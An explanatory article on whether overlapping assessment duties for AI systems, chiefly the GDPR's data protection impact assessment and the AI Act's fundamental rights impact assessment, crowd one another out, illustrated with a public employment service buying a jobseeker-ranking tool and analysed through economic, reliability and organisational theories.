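# Competing Impact Assessments in AI Oversight: Do They Crowd One Another Out?

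## What impact assessments are and what crowding out would mean

An impact assessment is a structured study of how a project or system is likely to affect people or the environment, which an organisation makes before a decision. The United States required the first ones in 1970, for federal projects such as dams and highways. Legislators and regulators have since extended the idea to government databases, companies' effects on human rights, research, automated decisions and, most recently, the most capable AI models. Each time, they wrote a new rule with its own form and its own body to receive the result, and they mostly left the older rules in place. The term "assessment regime" covers both the rule and the body. An organisation that buys a single AI system may therefore now have to complete several assessments of it.

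Crowding out would mean that one of these regimes causes organisations to carry out another less often, less well or with less effect than they otherwise would. Because this is a causal claim, showing that assessments are expensive, or that many are bad, is not enough to establish it.

### The steps of an assessment

A public employment service, the government office that helps unemployed people find work, might want to buy a tool that ranks jobseekers so it can decide who gets a place on a training course. The tool might rank them by how soon each is likely to find a job. Most kinds of impact assessment would take the office through roughly the same five steps.

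Screening determines whether the office needs an assessment. Under data protection law, that depends on whether the tool's use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, it depends largely on whether the tool's purpose appears in a list of sensitive uses. Scoping then sets what the study will examine: which decisions the ranking informs, which groups it affects, and what the office would do if it bought nothing. In prediction, the main analytical stage, the office might run the tool on last year's records, count the people it wrongly expected to find work quickly, and check whether those mistakes fall more often on older people or on parents returning to work. In mitigation, the office responds to what it found, for example by dropping a variable, letting counsellors override the ranking, opening a complaints route,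 or deciding not to buy the tool. In review, someone other than the writer checks the study, the decision-maker takes account of it, and the office revisits it when the tool or its use changes.

Guides divide these steps differently. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written mainly for public authorities by ECNL, a civil-society law centre, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, has five phases. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form covering two assessments, has a separate screening for each because an AI system can need one and not the other.

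The two assessments in that form matter most for the employment service. The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) comes from Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It must describe the processing of personal data, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures against them. The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) comes from Article 27 of the AI Act. The current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, gives it six elements:

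- the processes in which the organisation will use the system;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the categories of people and groups whom the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- the measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints.

The two assessments largely overlap. Both require a description of the tool, an account of the risks and a set of safeguards. Only the DPIA requires the office to assess whether it needs to process the data. The FRIA covers people whose data the tool never uses, such as a jobseeker's children. Neither list includes alternatives to buying the tool, which an environmental assessor would expect to see near the top.

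### From dams to frontier models

In 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) began requiring federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental effects before any major action. The environmental impact assessment (EIA) grew out of this requirement, and researchers now have half a century of its results to study. In the 1990s and 2000s, officials borrowed the format for government databases and called it the privacy impact assessment (PIA). The GDPR then made a version of it compulsory for high-risk data processing across the EU, in both the public and private sectors.

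Human rights assessment has a different origin, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed these principles in 2011, and they call on companies to find out what harm they do to people's rights and to act on what they find. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) traces the development from those principles to the AI Act. It is an advice note for EU-funded researchers, not official EU guidance, and it also covers ways to combine a FRIA with an ethics assessment, which originated in the review of research proposals. On the legal side, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had already set out key elements for a model FRIA template when the Act was new.

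Algorithmic impact assessment applies impact assessment to automated decisions. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire whose score determines how many safeguards a department must add. Frontier risk assessment, the newest branch, covers severe, large-scale harm that a developer's most capable models could cause. Developers began with voluntary frameworks, and the EU now has a code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the part of that code that requires developers to allocate four kinds of responsibility (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in their safety and security frameworks.

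The subject of impact assessments has changed a good deal over time. People living near a proposed dam know they are its neighbours and can attend a hearing, whereas people placed at the bottom of a list by a ranking tool may never learn that the list existed. At nearly every stage, though, the organisation that wants to go ahead has written the assessment or paid for it. The work required by several regimes therefore tends to fall to the same few people, and there would be much less reason to worry about crowding out if it did not.

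### Which regimes one AI system can trigger

A single system is unlikely to trigger every requirement in the table below, because Canada's rule binds Canadian departments and the rest are European. But the same product can be sold in both places.

| Regime | Trigger | Who assesses | Who reviews | What becomes public | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA (GDPR, Article 35) | Processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people | The body that decides why and how to use the data, with advice from its data protection officer | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains after mitigation | Nothing under the GDPR itself; see the FRIA row for public bodies | 25 May 2018 |
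| FRIA (AI Act, Article 27) | Use of a listed high-risk system (except in critical infrastructure) by a public body or a private provider of public services; use by anyone of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | The deployer, meaning the body that uses the system | The market surveillance authority, the national body that polices the Act, receives the results | Public bodies file summaries of both the FRIA and the DPIA in an EU database | 2 December 2027 |
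| Conformity assessment (AI Act, Article 43) | Sale or supply of a high-risk system | The provider, meaning the body that develops or supplies the system | For most listed uses nobody before sale; an outside certifier for some biometric systems and products | A database entry with the declaration of conformity | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Frontier risk assessment (AI Act and code of practice) | A general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" in the Act's sense | The model's provider | The AI Office, a part of the European Commission | Summaries, where they help to manage the risk | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
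| Platform risk assessment (Digital Services Act) | AI inside a very large online platform or search engine | The platform | Independent auditors and the European Commission | Reports, after the audit | August 2023 for the first platforms |
| Algorithmic impact assessment (Canada) | A federal department automates an administrative decision | The department | Peer reviewers, at the higher impact levels | The completed assessment | April 2019, with compliance due by April 2020 |
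| Ethics appraisal (EU research funding) | A research proposal that raises ethical issues | The applicant | Ethics experts for the funder | No general duty to publish | Each funding application |

Conformity assessment is included because it uses up the same expertise, although it is closer to a product check than to an impact assessment. It determines whether a system meets the Act's technical requirements, regardless of who uses it.

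Enforcement of the obligations in the frontier row is recent. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office made its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers.

National rules can also add to the number of assessments. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the Act fully harmonises providers' duties but that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public bodies, so national authorities may demand stricter scrutiny before deployment. If that is right, a vendor's public customers may face several sets of national rules even though the vendor faces only one European set.

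### The employment service and its vendor

Suppose a software company builds the ranking tool and the employment service buys it. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and the employment service is the deployer.

The company must show that the tool meets the Act's requirements, and for this kind of use it checks its own work, with no outside certifier. It writes technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, registers the tool, and gives the employment service instructions that cover the tool's limits and risks. If it trains the tool on personal data, it may have to do its own DPIA for that training. If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, and that model counts as a systemic risk, the other company must do a frontier risk assessment, which goes to the AI Office and not to the employment service.

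The office has more obligations. It must assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, keep its logs and tell jobseekers that it uses the tool on them. It must carry out a DPIA, because scoring people to ration public help is a clear case of high-risk processing. It must also carry out a FRIA before first use, notify the market surveillance authority of the results and register its use of the tool. If the office puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it, it also takes on the provider's obligations.

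It is not always clear whether a tool counts as high-risk under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI for the "recruitment or selection" of people, such as filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits and services. A tool that ranks jobseekers for an employer's vacancy looks like the first use, and a tool that rations training places looks like the second. A public body owes a FRIA in either case. But a tool that only orders a counsellor's calendar might fall under neither heading, and then the office would owe no FRIA. A private recruitment agency could use the same tool to filter candidates and owe a DPIA but no FRIA, unless it provides a public service.

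### Article 27(4) and the 2026 amendment

Article 27(4) deals with the overlap between the two assessments. Its original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, provided that where a DPIA already meets one of the FRIA's obligations, the FRIA "shall complement that data protection impact assessment". This could be read as requiring the office to write up only what the DPIA has missed, or to produce a complete second document alongside it.

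The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, has since replaced paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 27 and removed the words "shall complement". Where the DPIA already meets an obligation, the deployer may now cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA or copy the relevant parts into it. The template that the AI Office has to write must offer the same option. Paragraphs 1 to 3 are unchanged, so the six elements and the notification remain compulsory. None of the amending regulation's 47 recitals gives a reason for this particular change, although an early one refers to a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and another to overlaps between laws.

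In practice, the employment service can describe its data flows once, in the DPIA, and refer to that description in the FRIA. It must still write whatever the DPIA lacks and judge for itself which obligations the DPIA "already" meets. The change could reduce crowding out or worsen it. It saves hours of retyping, which staff might spend on analysis, but it also makes it easy to fill a FRIA with cross-references. And since the GDPR does not require organisations to file their DPIAs routinely, a cross-reference alone may direct the market surveillance authority to a document it does not hold.

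The Omnibus also postponed the application of Article 27 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Older pages still give the original date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a notice of 16 November 2026, confirms the new date and opens the draft template to comment.

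Older products get a further delay. If a type of system is already on the market on 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A type counts as on the market once its first unit is sold, so if the vendor sells one copy in 2027 and never significantly changes the design, an employment service that buys another copy in 2029 may have until August 2030 to comply.

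### Three claims, and what would show each

To say that the FRIA crowds out the DPIA is to compare the DPIA an office carries out under a FRIA duty with the one it would have carried out without that duty. Only one of the two can be observed, so every test needs a substitute for the other, and most of the difficulty lies in finding a good one.

Article 27 covers some deployers and not others, which allows a fairly good comparison. From December 2027, a public employment service and a private recruitment agency that use the same new tool will both take on the Act's general duties for deployers, and both will already owe a DPIA. Only the public service will also owe the FRIA and have to register. If independent graders scored DPIAs out of ten, and the public service's average fell from 6 to 5 after the duty began while the agency's fell from 6 to 5.5, the FRIA and the registration duty together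 could account for only half a point of the public service's one-point drop. Even that assumes that nothing else, such as a budget cut, affected public bodies in the same year. DPIA scores could also rise, because the Act obliges deployers to use the provider's information in their DPIAs and obliges public deployers to file a DPIA summary that the GDPR does not require them to publish.

**Divided attention** is the claim that assessors, regulators and the public have limited hours, and that a new regime takes some of them from an old one. Suppose a DPIA takes 40 hours and a FRIA takes 30, and each includes the same 10 hours of work describing the tool and the people it affects. If that description is fully reused, the pair takes 60 hours, and an officer with 50 hours to spare is 10 short. The officer could spend less time on the DPIA, but could equally spend less on the FRIA, or the office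 could hire someone. To show divided attention, a researcher would have to find that the time or care spent on the older assessment fell when the new duty arrived, and fell by more than in comparable bodies without that duty. A survey of overworked officers would not show this. The same test works for regulators. Member States choose which bodies enforce the AI Act, so a researcher could compare an authority that receives both kinds of assessment with one that receives only DPIAs.

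**Forum shopping** means choosing, among available rules, regulators or certifiers, the one likely to be most lenient. The DPIA and the FRIA leave little room for it, because doing one does not excuse the office from the other. Other parts of the Act offer more choice. A provider of a biometric system that has applied the harmonised standards may either check its own work or use an outside certifier, and when it needs a certifier it may generally choose any of them. Evidence of forum shopping would have to show that firms choose the lenient option because it is lenient, and not because it is quicker, cheaper or better informed. Evidence of crowding out would also have to show that the stricter route lost cases, or softened its standards to keep them, compared with how it did before the lenient route existed or how it does where firms have no alternative. The employment service that describes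 its tool as a calendar aid is avoiding a regime, which is slightly different from forum shopping. This counts as crowding out only if a lighter regime made the avoidance possible or respectable.

**Paper compliance** means producing the required document without letting it affect the decision. It can happen under a single regime, so evidence of crowding out would have to show that it became more common in the older assessment after a newer one was introduced. The new Article 27(4) allows identical passages in a DPIA and a FRIA, so counting copied paragraphs will reveal little about whether anybody thought about them. A better measure is how often an office changed a tool's settings, added a safeguard or dropped a purchase after its DPIA. Researchers could compare this rate before and after the FRIA duty began, and do the same for bodies that owe only the DPIA. Dates also help, because a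 DPIA that an office finishes after signing the contract is unlikely to have influenced the contract.

All of these tests need a record of what DPIAs looked like before the new duties take effect, and that record is mostly private. The public summaries in the EU database will start only when the duties do, too late to serve as a baseline. Researchers who want a baseline will have to collect DPIAs from public bodies and recruitment agencies before December 2027, by asking for them or, for public bodies, through freedom of information requests.

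## Theory: divided effort, overlapping checks and the choice of assessor

Until researchers collect those DPIAs, they have mostly theory to go on. Economists and students of organisations developed the relevant models years ago to study teachers, aircraft engines, patent owners and personnel departments. Applied to an office that owes two or three assessments, different models predict that a new duty could worsen the older assessment, improve it, or make each assessment worse but the set of them better. The result depends on a few facts, such as whether the budget grows with the duties and whether one officer writes everything.

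### Tasks that compete for the same effort

The standard account of divided effort comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They study an employer (the "principal") who wants a worker (the "agent") to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their main examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills reasonably well but are poor measures of curiosity or clear thinking. A bonus for scores makes teachers work harder, as its supporters want. It also leads them to spend less time on activities such as creative writing, because they could earn more by using that time for test practice.

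In the formal version, the teacher chooses how much effort to put into each task, t₁ for basic skills and t₂ for thinking skills, and bears a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The school sees a noisy measure of the effort and pays a fixed wage plus a rate α for each measured unit. The teacher adds effort to a task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. A higher rate for basic skills raises effort on basic skills. Its effect on thinking skills depends on C₁₂, the change in the cost of an extra unit of one task when the teacher does a little more of the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and time on one makes time on the other harder to find. If it is negative, they are complements, and work on one makes the other easier.

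Whether a higher reward for one task reduces or increases effort on the other depends on the sign of C₁₂. Suppose the cost of effort is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + c·t₁t₂, where c is the value of C₁₂, and a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the worker, in money or in professional pride. If c = 0.5, the worker puts 0.67 units into each task. Raising the reward for the measured task to 1.5 doubles effort on it to 1.33 and halves effort on the other to 0.33. If c = −0.5, so that effort on one task lowers the cost of effort on the other, the worker starts with 2 units on each. The same rise in reward then increases effort on the measured task to 2.67 and on the other to 2.33.

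Holmstrom and Milgrom then ask what the employer should pay when it cannot measure thinking skills at all. The best rate for basic skills is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)),

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more of each kind of teaching, r is the teacher's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the test, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it. A positive C₁₂ reduces the numerator, so the school should pay less for scores, possibly nothing. A negative C₁₂ increases it. The same reasoning explains for them why homeowners rarely write a lateness penalty into a building contract. Lateness is easy to measure, but a builder who races the clock will stop paying attention to details that the homeowner cannot specify. If those details are essential, a flat fee is best even for a builder who does not mind risk.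 (They assume that people will do some work, and do it willingly, without any bonus, which seems about right for most data protection officers.)

A data protection officer's incentive is to avoid a fine, an inquiry or an awkward letter, not to earn a payment per assessment, and the "test score" is whatever an authority can see. The employment service has to notify the market surveillance authority of its FRIA results, while the full DPIA normally stays in the office's own files. If the authority chases missing notifications and nobody asks for DPIAs, the substitutes case predicts that the officer will shift care from the DPIA to the FRIA. It also predicts that, within each document, care will shift towards what an authority can easily see, such as whether the office has filled in the box on affected groups, and away from what is harder to see, such as whether anyone first ran the tool on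 last year's records.

The two assessments could just as easily be complements. To write the FRIA, the officer gets error rates by age group from the vendor and spends an afternoon with the counsellors who will use the ranking. The risk section of the DPIA then takes less work and comes out better, so stricter enforcement of the FRIA raises the quality of both. For many offices, C₁₂ probably has a different sign for different parts of the job, because the information gathered helps both assessments but writing each one up leaves less time for the other.

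Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a neglected task either by rewarding it or by cutting the reward for the task that competes with it. When nobody can measure the neglected task, only the second works. A regulator who worries about shallow analysis might therefore do better to relax the penalties for late or untidy paperwork than to add a penalty for shallowness that it cannot apply. The employer can also redesign the jobs. In their model of two workers sharing many small tasks, the best arrangement gives the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other. For the employment service, that would mean one person handles forms, deadlines and registration while another does the analysis. A large ministry could split the work this way, but a municipal office with a single part-time privacy officer could not.

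### A hundred hours

A fixed budget is simpler to work through than the incentive model. Suppose a team has 100 hours a year for one AI system, and each assessment takes 20 hours to describe what the system does, what data it uses and whom it affects. The remaining hours go to analysis.

| Arrangement | Hours on description | Hours on analysis | Analysis per assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regimes, two descriptions | 40 | 60 | 30 |
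| Three regimes, three descriptions | 60 | 40 | 13.3 |
| Three regimes, one shared description | 20 | 80 | 26.7 |

Adding a third regime with its own description cuts the analysis time for each assessment by more than half, because the team must write a third description and then split the remaining time three ways. If all three regimes share one description, analysis time per assessment falls by only about a tenth from its level under the original two regimes, and total analysis time rises from 60 hours to 80.

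The 26.7 hours are close to the original 30 partly because the original pair wasted 20 hours on a duplicate description. If the two existing regimes had already shared one description, as the amended Article 27(4) makes easier for the DPIA and the FRIA, each would have had 40 hours for analysis, and adding the third regime would have cut that by a third. Sharing gives each regime more hours for analysis however many regimes there are, but each new regime still takes hours from the others.

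A budget that grows with the number of regimes prevents crowding out. With two regimes and 100 hours, the team has 50 hours per regime, 20 for a description and 30 for analysis. If a third regime brings 50 hours of its own, the team still has 30 hours for each analysis. If the three assessments share one description, the team needs only 110 hours to keep each analysis at 30. If they can also share a 5-hour test of the tool, each needs only 25 hours of separate analysis, and the total falls back to 100. The assessments are then complements.

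All of the crowding out in this example therefore results from assuming that the budget is fixed and that nothing carries over. A fixed budget is often a fair assumption in the short run, since public bodies set budgets yearly and cannot train a specialist in a month, but it is much weaker over several years. A privacy officer can use a new legal duty to finally justify a second post, and if the third regime brought 60 hours instead of 50, each assessment would get more analysis than before.

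Small duties can be more burdensome than their size suggests. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, getting a worker to put even a little effort into a new task can carry a fixed cost, because the incentive has to be strong enough to get the worker to start. The 20-hour description is similar, since it takes the same time however short the assessment is. Five short assessments with their own descriptions use up all 100 hours before any analysis begins, whereas one long assessment leaves 80 hours for analysis.

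### The case for overlap

In the arguments so far, a second assessment takes effort away from the first. Martin Landau, in his 1969 essay *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, treated a second check as insurance. He began with an emergency landing he had been through as a passenger, when the rudder malfunctioned and the pilot used other parts of the aircraft to do its work. Landau thought government offices should have the same ability to compensate for a failed part, and that reformers were removing it.

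Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military procurement, quotes Landau's description of the ideal he opposed: an organisation whose units fit together exactly, with nothing left to chance. Such an organisation fails whenever one unit fails. Landau countered this ideal with John von Neumann's proof that a system built from unreliable parts can be more reliable than any of them. Adding duplicates one at a time makes the chance of failure shrink geometrically. Duplicates also expose mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces a passage in which Landau warned that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors.

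The opposite view also has a long history. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, a chapter on whether redundancy leads to overload, returns to a dispute of the early 1940s and credits Herman Finer with the conventional position that democratic responsibility rests on clear lines of command and control. Most complaints about duplicate AI assessments are versions of Finer's position.

Applied to assessments, Landau's argument rests on multiplying the shares of problems that each assessment misses. Suppose one careful assessment misses 30% of the serious problems with a tool, while two hurried ones each miss a share m, independently of each other. Together the hurried assessments miss a share m², so they do better than the careful one as long as m² is below 0.3, which means m is below about 0.55. If each misses half of the problems, for example, the pair misses a quarter. Three independent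 assessments can each miss up to about 67% and still do better together than the careful one.

This suggests combining the two theories. If 30 hours of analysis leave 30% of the problems undiscovered, and each hour finds the same fraction of the remaining problems, then 60 hours would leave 9%. Under these assumptions, the three arrangements of the 100 hours give the following results.

| Arrangement | One assessment misses | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the same blind spots |
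|---|---|---|---|
| Two regimes, two descriptions | 30% | 9% | 30% |
| Three regimes, three descriptions | 59% | 20% | 59% |
| Three regimes, one shared description | 34% | 4% | 34% |

In the bottom row, each assessment is slightly worse than it was under two regimes (34% missed against 30%), but if the assessments are independent, the set as a whole misses less than half as much. If they all have the same blind spots, adding the third regime only makes detection slightly worse. A researcher who graded only the DPIAs would report crowding out in both cases, and would be right by the definition, even though jobseekers are better protected when the assessments are independent.

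The figures in the middle column depend only on total hours, though. On the assumption behind the table, a single officer with 80 hours would also miss only 4%, so the table doesn't show that three assessors are better than one with the same total time. Landau's case also requires that one person eventually stops finding new problems, however long they look. This is plausible. For example, a data protection specialist who follows the data will not think of the jobseeker's children, however many days they spend, because no data about them enters the system.

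### How independence fails

Engineers have used Landau's multiplication for decades, and Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, examines what goes wrong with it in aviation. If a component fails once in 10,000 trials, two of them should fail together once in 100 million, but only if they fail independently. The Ariane 5 rocket lost its guidance on its first flight in June 1996. One computer shut down when it encountered a number too large for it to handle, and the backup, an identical computer running identical software, shut down within milliseconds for the same reason.

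An officer who pastes the risk section of the DPIA into the FRIA has built the same sort of backup. The amount of copying that it takes to ruin the benefit is surprisingly small. Take the two hurried assessments that each miss half the problems, and let the officer copy a share s of the second from the first. In the copied part a problem that the first assessment missed is missing from the second as well, so the pair overlooks 50% there and 25% elsewhere, or 25% + 25% × s overall. At s = 0.2 the pair overlooks 30%, no better than the single careful assessment. (This assumes that the problems are spread evenly over the text. If the officer copies only the description, most of the independence survives, but a data source missing from the description will then be missing from both.)

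Assessments can share more than text. Downer describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying into volcanic ash. The engines were in working order, but all four were exposed to the same cloud. Two assessors who both rely on the vendor's documentation are similarly exposed to whatever the vendor left out. In another of his cases, a Lockheed L-1011 suffered multiple engine failures because the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on all three engines without their seals. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans now have to assign different people to the same job on different engines. For the employment service, changing who writes an assessment may matter more than changing its form.

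Assessments by different authors are still not fully independent. Downer notes that separate design teams tend to converge if they have the same professional training and receive the problem in the same words. Two compliance officers filling in one official template fit this description. In the experiments he cites, diverse designs were safer than identical copies but less safe than fully independent designs would have been. Using different sources of information also helps, as when US Navy navigators check a satellite position against bearings on landmarks. The employment service could base its DPIA on the data flows and its FRIA on conversations with counsellors and jobseekers. Joint templates save hours, but they make it tempting to use the same information for both.

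Extra checks can also make things worse. Downer imagines an aircraft whose engines each fail on one flight in ten, with one failure in ten causing an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Four engines are far less likely than two to all fail together, but they roughly double the risk of an explosion, so the four-engined aircraft crashes more often (on about 3.9% of flights, against 2.8%). The equivalent in assessment would be a manager using a shallow, favourable FRIA to dismiss a critical DPIA that might otherwise have prevailed.

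Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned against responding to the attacks of September 2001 simply by posting more guards at nuclear sites. He gave three reasons why more guards might reduce security: a single failure may affect all the guards at once (common-mode error), each guard may believe that another will take up the slack (social shirking), and people may take more risks because they feel protected (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, added guards one by one to a simulated security system, and the results supported two of the three reasons, including common-mode error. A simulation can only show that the mechanism is coherent. Observation is needed to find out whether privacy officers relax when they know that a colleague is writing a FRIA. Such shirking would be crowding out even in an office with plenty of staff time.

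Landau also assumed that the overlapping units would try. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier work for treating what agencies do as given. In his game-theoretic model, a political principal chooses how many agencies to put on a task, the agencies may have different goals from the principal, and each decides how hard to work. The 55% threshold is then no longer fixed, because m may rise as soon as a second assessor appears.

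### Choosing who certifies

The employment service has to do both the DPIA and the FRIA, but a vendor that needs an outside certifier can generally choose which one to use. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) explains why an owner who has to persuade buyers often will not pick the softest certifier available.

In their model, certifiers differ in how much weight they give to the owner's interests relative to the buyers'. A soft certifier approves more products, but buyers know it is soft, so its approval persuades fewer of them. The longer working-paper version, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, describes the model in three stages. The owner picks a certifier, the certifier studies the product and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes, and buyers decide whether to adopt it.

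The equations appear in a companion paper, *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005). A buyer's benefit is a + b + c. Everybody can see a, the product's strength. Only the certifier finds out b, the hidden quality. The owner can add c, concessions such as a lower price. The certifier approves the product if a + b + c + απ is at least zero, where π is the owner's profit and α is the weight the certifier puts on it, so a large α means a soft certifier. Buyers adopt the product if the average product this certifier approves would leave them no worse off.

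A made-up example, which ignores concessions, illustrates the trade-off. Hidden quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10. One product has a visible strength of −2 and a weaker one has −4. Without a certificate, buyers would refuse both because hidden quality averages zero. If the owner of the stronger product finds a certifier that approves everything with hidden quality above −6, approved products have an average hidden quality of +2, so buyers break even and the owner succeeds 80% of the time. The same certificate would not sell the weaker product, since +2 does not make up for −4. Its owner needs a certifier with a pass mark of −2, whose approved products average +4, and succeeds 60% of the time. A certifier that cared only about buyers would set pass marks of +2 for the stronger product and +4 for the weaker one, and would approve them 40% and 30% of the time.

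In Lerner and Tirole's model, owners look for the most lenient certifier that buyers still believe, so weak products end up with stricter certifiers than strong ones. In the full model, the owner of the weak product also makes more concessions. In the working-paper version, they find that regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive products, and that partial regulation lowers social welfare for attractive ones.

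This reassuring result depends on buyers who know the certifiers' reputations and who bear the consequences of a bad product. It is doubtful that either condition holds for AI assessments. A certificate under the AI Act is a legal condition of sale, so a buyer may treat any valid certificate as good enough, and the person whom a face-recognition system misidentifies did not buy it. Take away the buyers' scepticism in the example, and both owners will choose a certifier that approves everything. (The usual remedy is to take the choice of assessor, or the payment, away from the firm, as an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, did.)

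Chiao and colleagues also show that when there are only a few certifiers, they can dictate terms to owners, and the link between strictness and concessions weakens. They compared the rules of nearly 60 standard-setting organisations, which endorse technical standards, and found that those friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, as the model predicts. The link was tighter in fields with many such organisations. Because the comparison covers rules at only one point in time, it cannot show whether a friendly organisation drew cases away from a strict one or led it to relax its rules.

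In other models, owners' behaviour is more varied. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008), in *Fear of Rejection?*, find conditions under which sellers apply first to a demanding certifier that does not publicise rejections, then try a less demanding one if it turns them down. The public then sees the certificate but not the earlier rejections. In Gill and Sgroi's *The Optimal Choice of Pre-launch Reviewer*, an owner who already knows how good the product is always wants a test, and chooses either the toughest or the softest one available, depending on how precise other information is. If they are right, firms' recorded choices should cluster at both extremes, and a firm that chose a tough test may have done so out of confidence.

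### Documents in place of decisions

An assessment can be given plenty of time, go to a competent reviewer and still change nothing. A shortage of hours or a lenient certifier cannot explain this, and sociologists have explained it better than economists have. In *When organizations rule*, a study of antidiscrimination law, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues describe a process they call legal endogeneity, in which the organisations that a law regulates come to shape what the law means.

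Roughly, the process begins when a law forbids discrimination without specifying what an employer must do. Employers respond with visible measures such as grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. People inside the organisations come to see these measures as signs of a fair employer. Judges then begin to treat them as signs of compliance with the law, sometimes without looking hard at whether they work. Once a written policy counts in court, an employer has less reason to do more than adopt one. This can happen without anyone being cynical, and the personnel manager who wrote the grievance procedure may well believe in it.

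Assessment duties are open to the same process, since they specify the required documents precisely but the required quality only vaguely. Article 27 requires the employment service to list the specific risks of harm to jobseekers but sets no standard for how well the service must look for them. The official template and the habits of the consultants who complete it will most likely fill that gap. If authorities then accept a neatly completed template as proof of care, the template becomes the standard.

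The important step for crowding out is the transfer of reviewers' habits from one regime to another. A new regime can teach reviewers to recognise a good assessment by its form, and they may then judge assessments under the older regime the same way. For example, a data protection authority that used to question offices closely about necessity might now receive DPIAs laid out like FRIAs, with the same tables and risk scores. If it comes to accept the tables in place of close questioning, the FRIA has weakened the DPIA, even though every officer still spends as long on the DPIA as before. A more demanding new regime could have the opposite effect. If a market surveillance authority routinely asked what the office had changed, it might shame the data protection authority into asking the same.

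The accounting scholar Michael Power reached a similar conclusion by studying auditing. In *The Audit Society*, he describes an explosion of checking in the United Kingdom and North America from the early 1980s, as medical, environmental, teaching and value-for-money audits joined financial ones, and traces it to political demands for accountability and control. To pass these audits, organisations have to put their performance into a form that somebody can audit. Work that leaves a record then counts for more than work that does not. An email in which the counsellors raise no objection goes into the file, but the more useful conversation, in which a counsellor explained why she ignores the ranking for people over sixty, probably does not.

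Power's later paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), describes a "logic of the audit trail" that creates the conditions for its own expansion. He adds that accounting and auditing do not inherently destroy value and may add to it. This matters for AI assessments because a dated record of what the employment service knew when it bought the tool is very useful to a jobseeker who complains two years later, even if writing it changed nobody's mind at the time.

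Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher and Power's audited organisation both drift towards what others can see, but they differ in what would reverse the drift. The teacher knows that thinking skills matter and returns to teaching them once the bonus ends. In an organisation of the kind Power describes, people may have stopped distinguishing the record from the work, so cutting a penalty or adding hours would mostly produce more record-keeping.

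### Where the models disagree

The table sets out what should happen to the employment service's DPIA, and to its assessments as a set, on each account.

| Event | Divided effort | Overlapping checks | Symbolic compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new duty arrives and the budget stays fixed | The DPIA gets worse, unless work on the new assessment makes the DPIA easier | The DPIA may get worse while the set misses fewer problems | The DPIA looks the same or better and influences fewer decisions |
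| The new duty brings its own staff and money | No harm to the DPIA | The set misses fewer problems | The DPIA still turns into a form |
| The law allows copying between assessments | More hours for analysis, so both improve | Less independence, so the set misses more | The copied wording becomes the accepted standard |
| An authority enforces the new duty strictly | The DPIA suffers if the tasks compete, and gains if they help each other | A gain if the new assessor finds different problems | Better documents and the same decisions |

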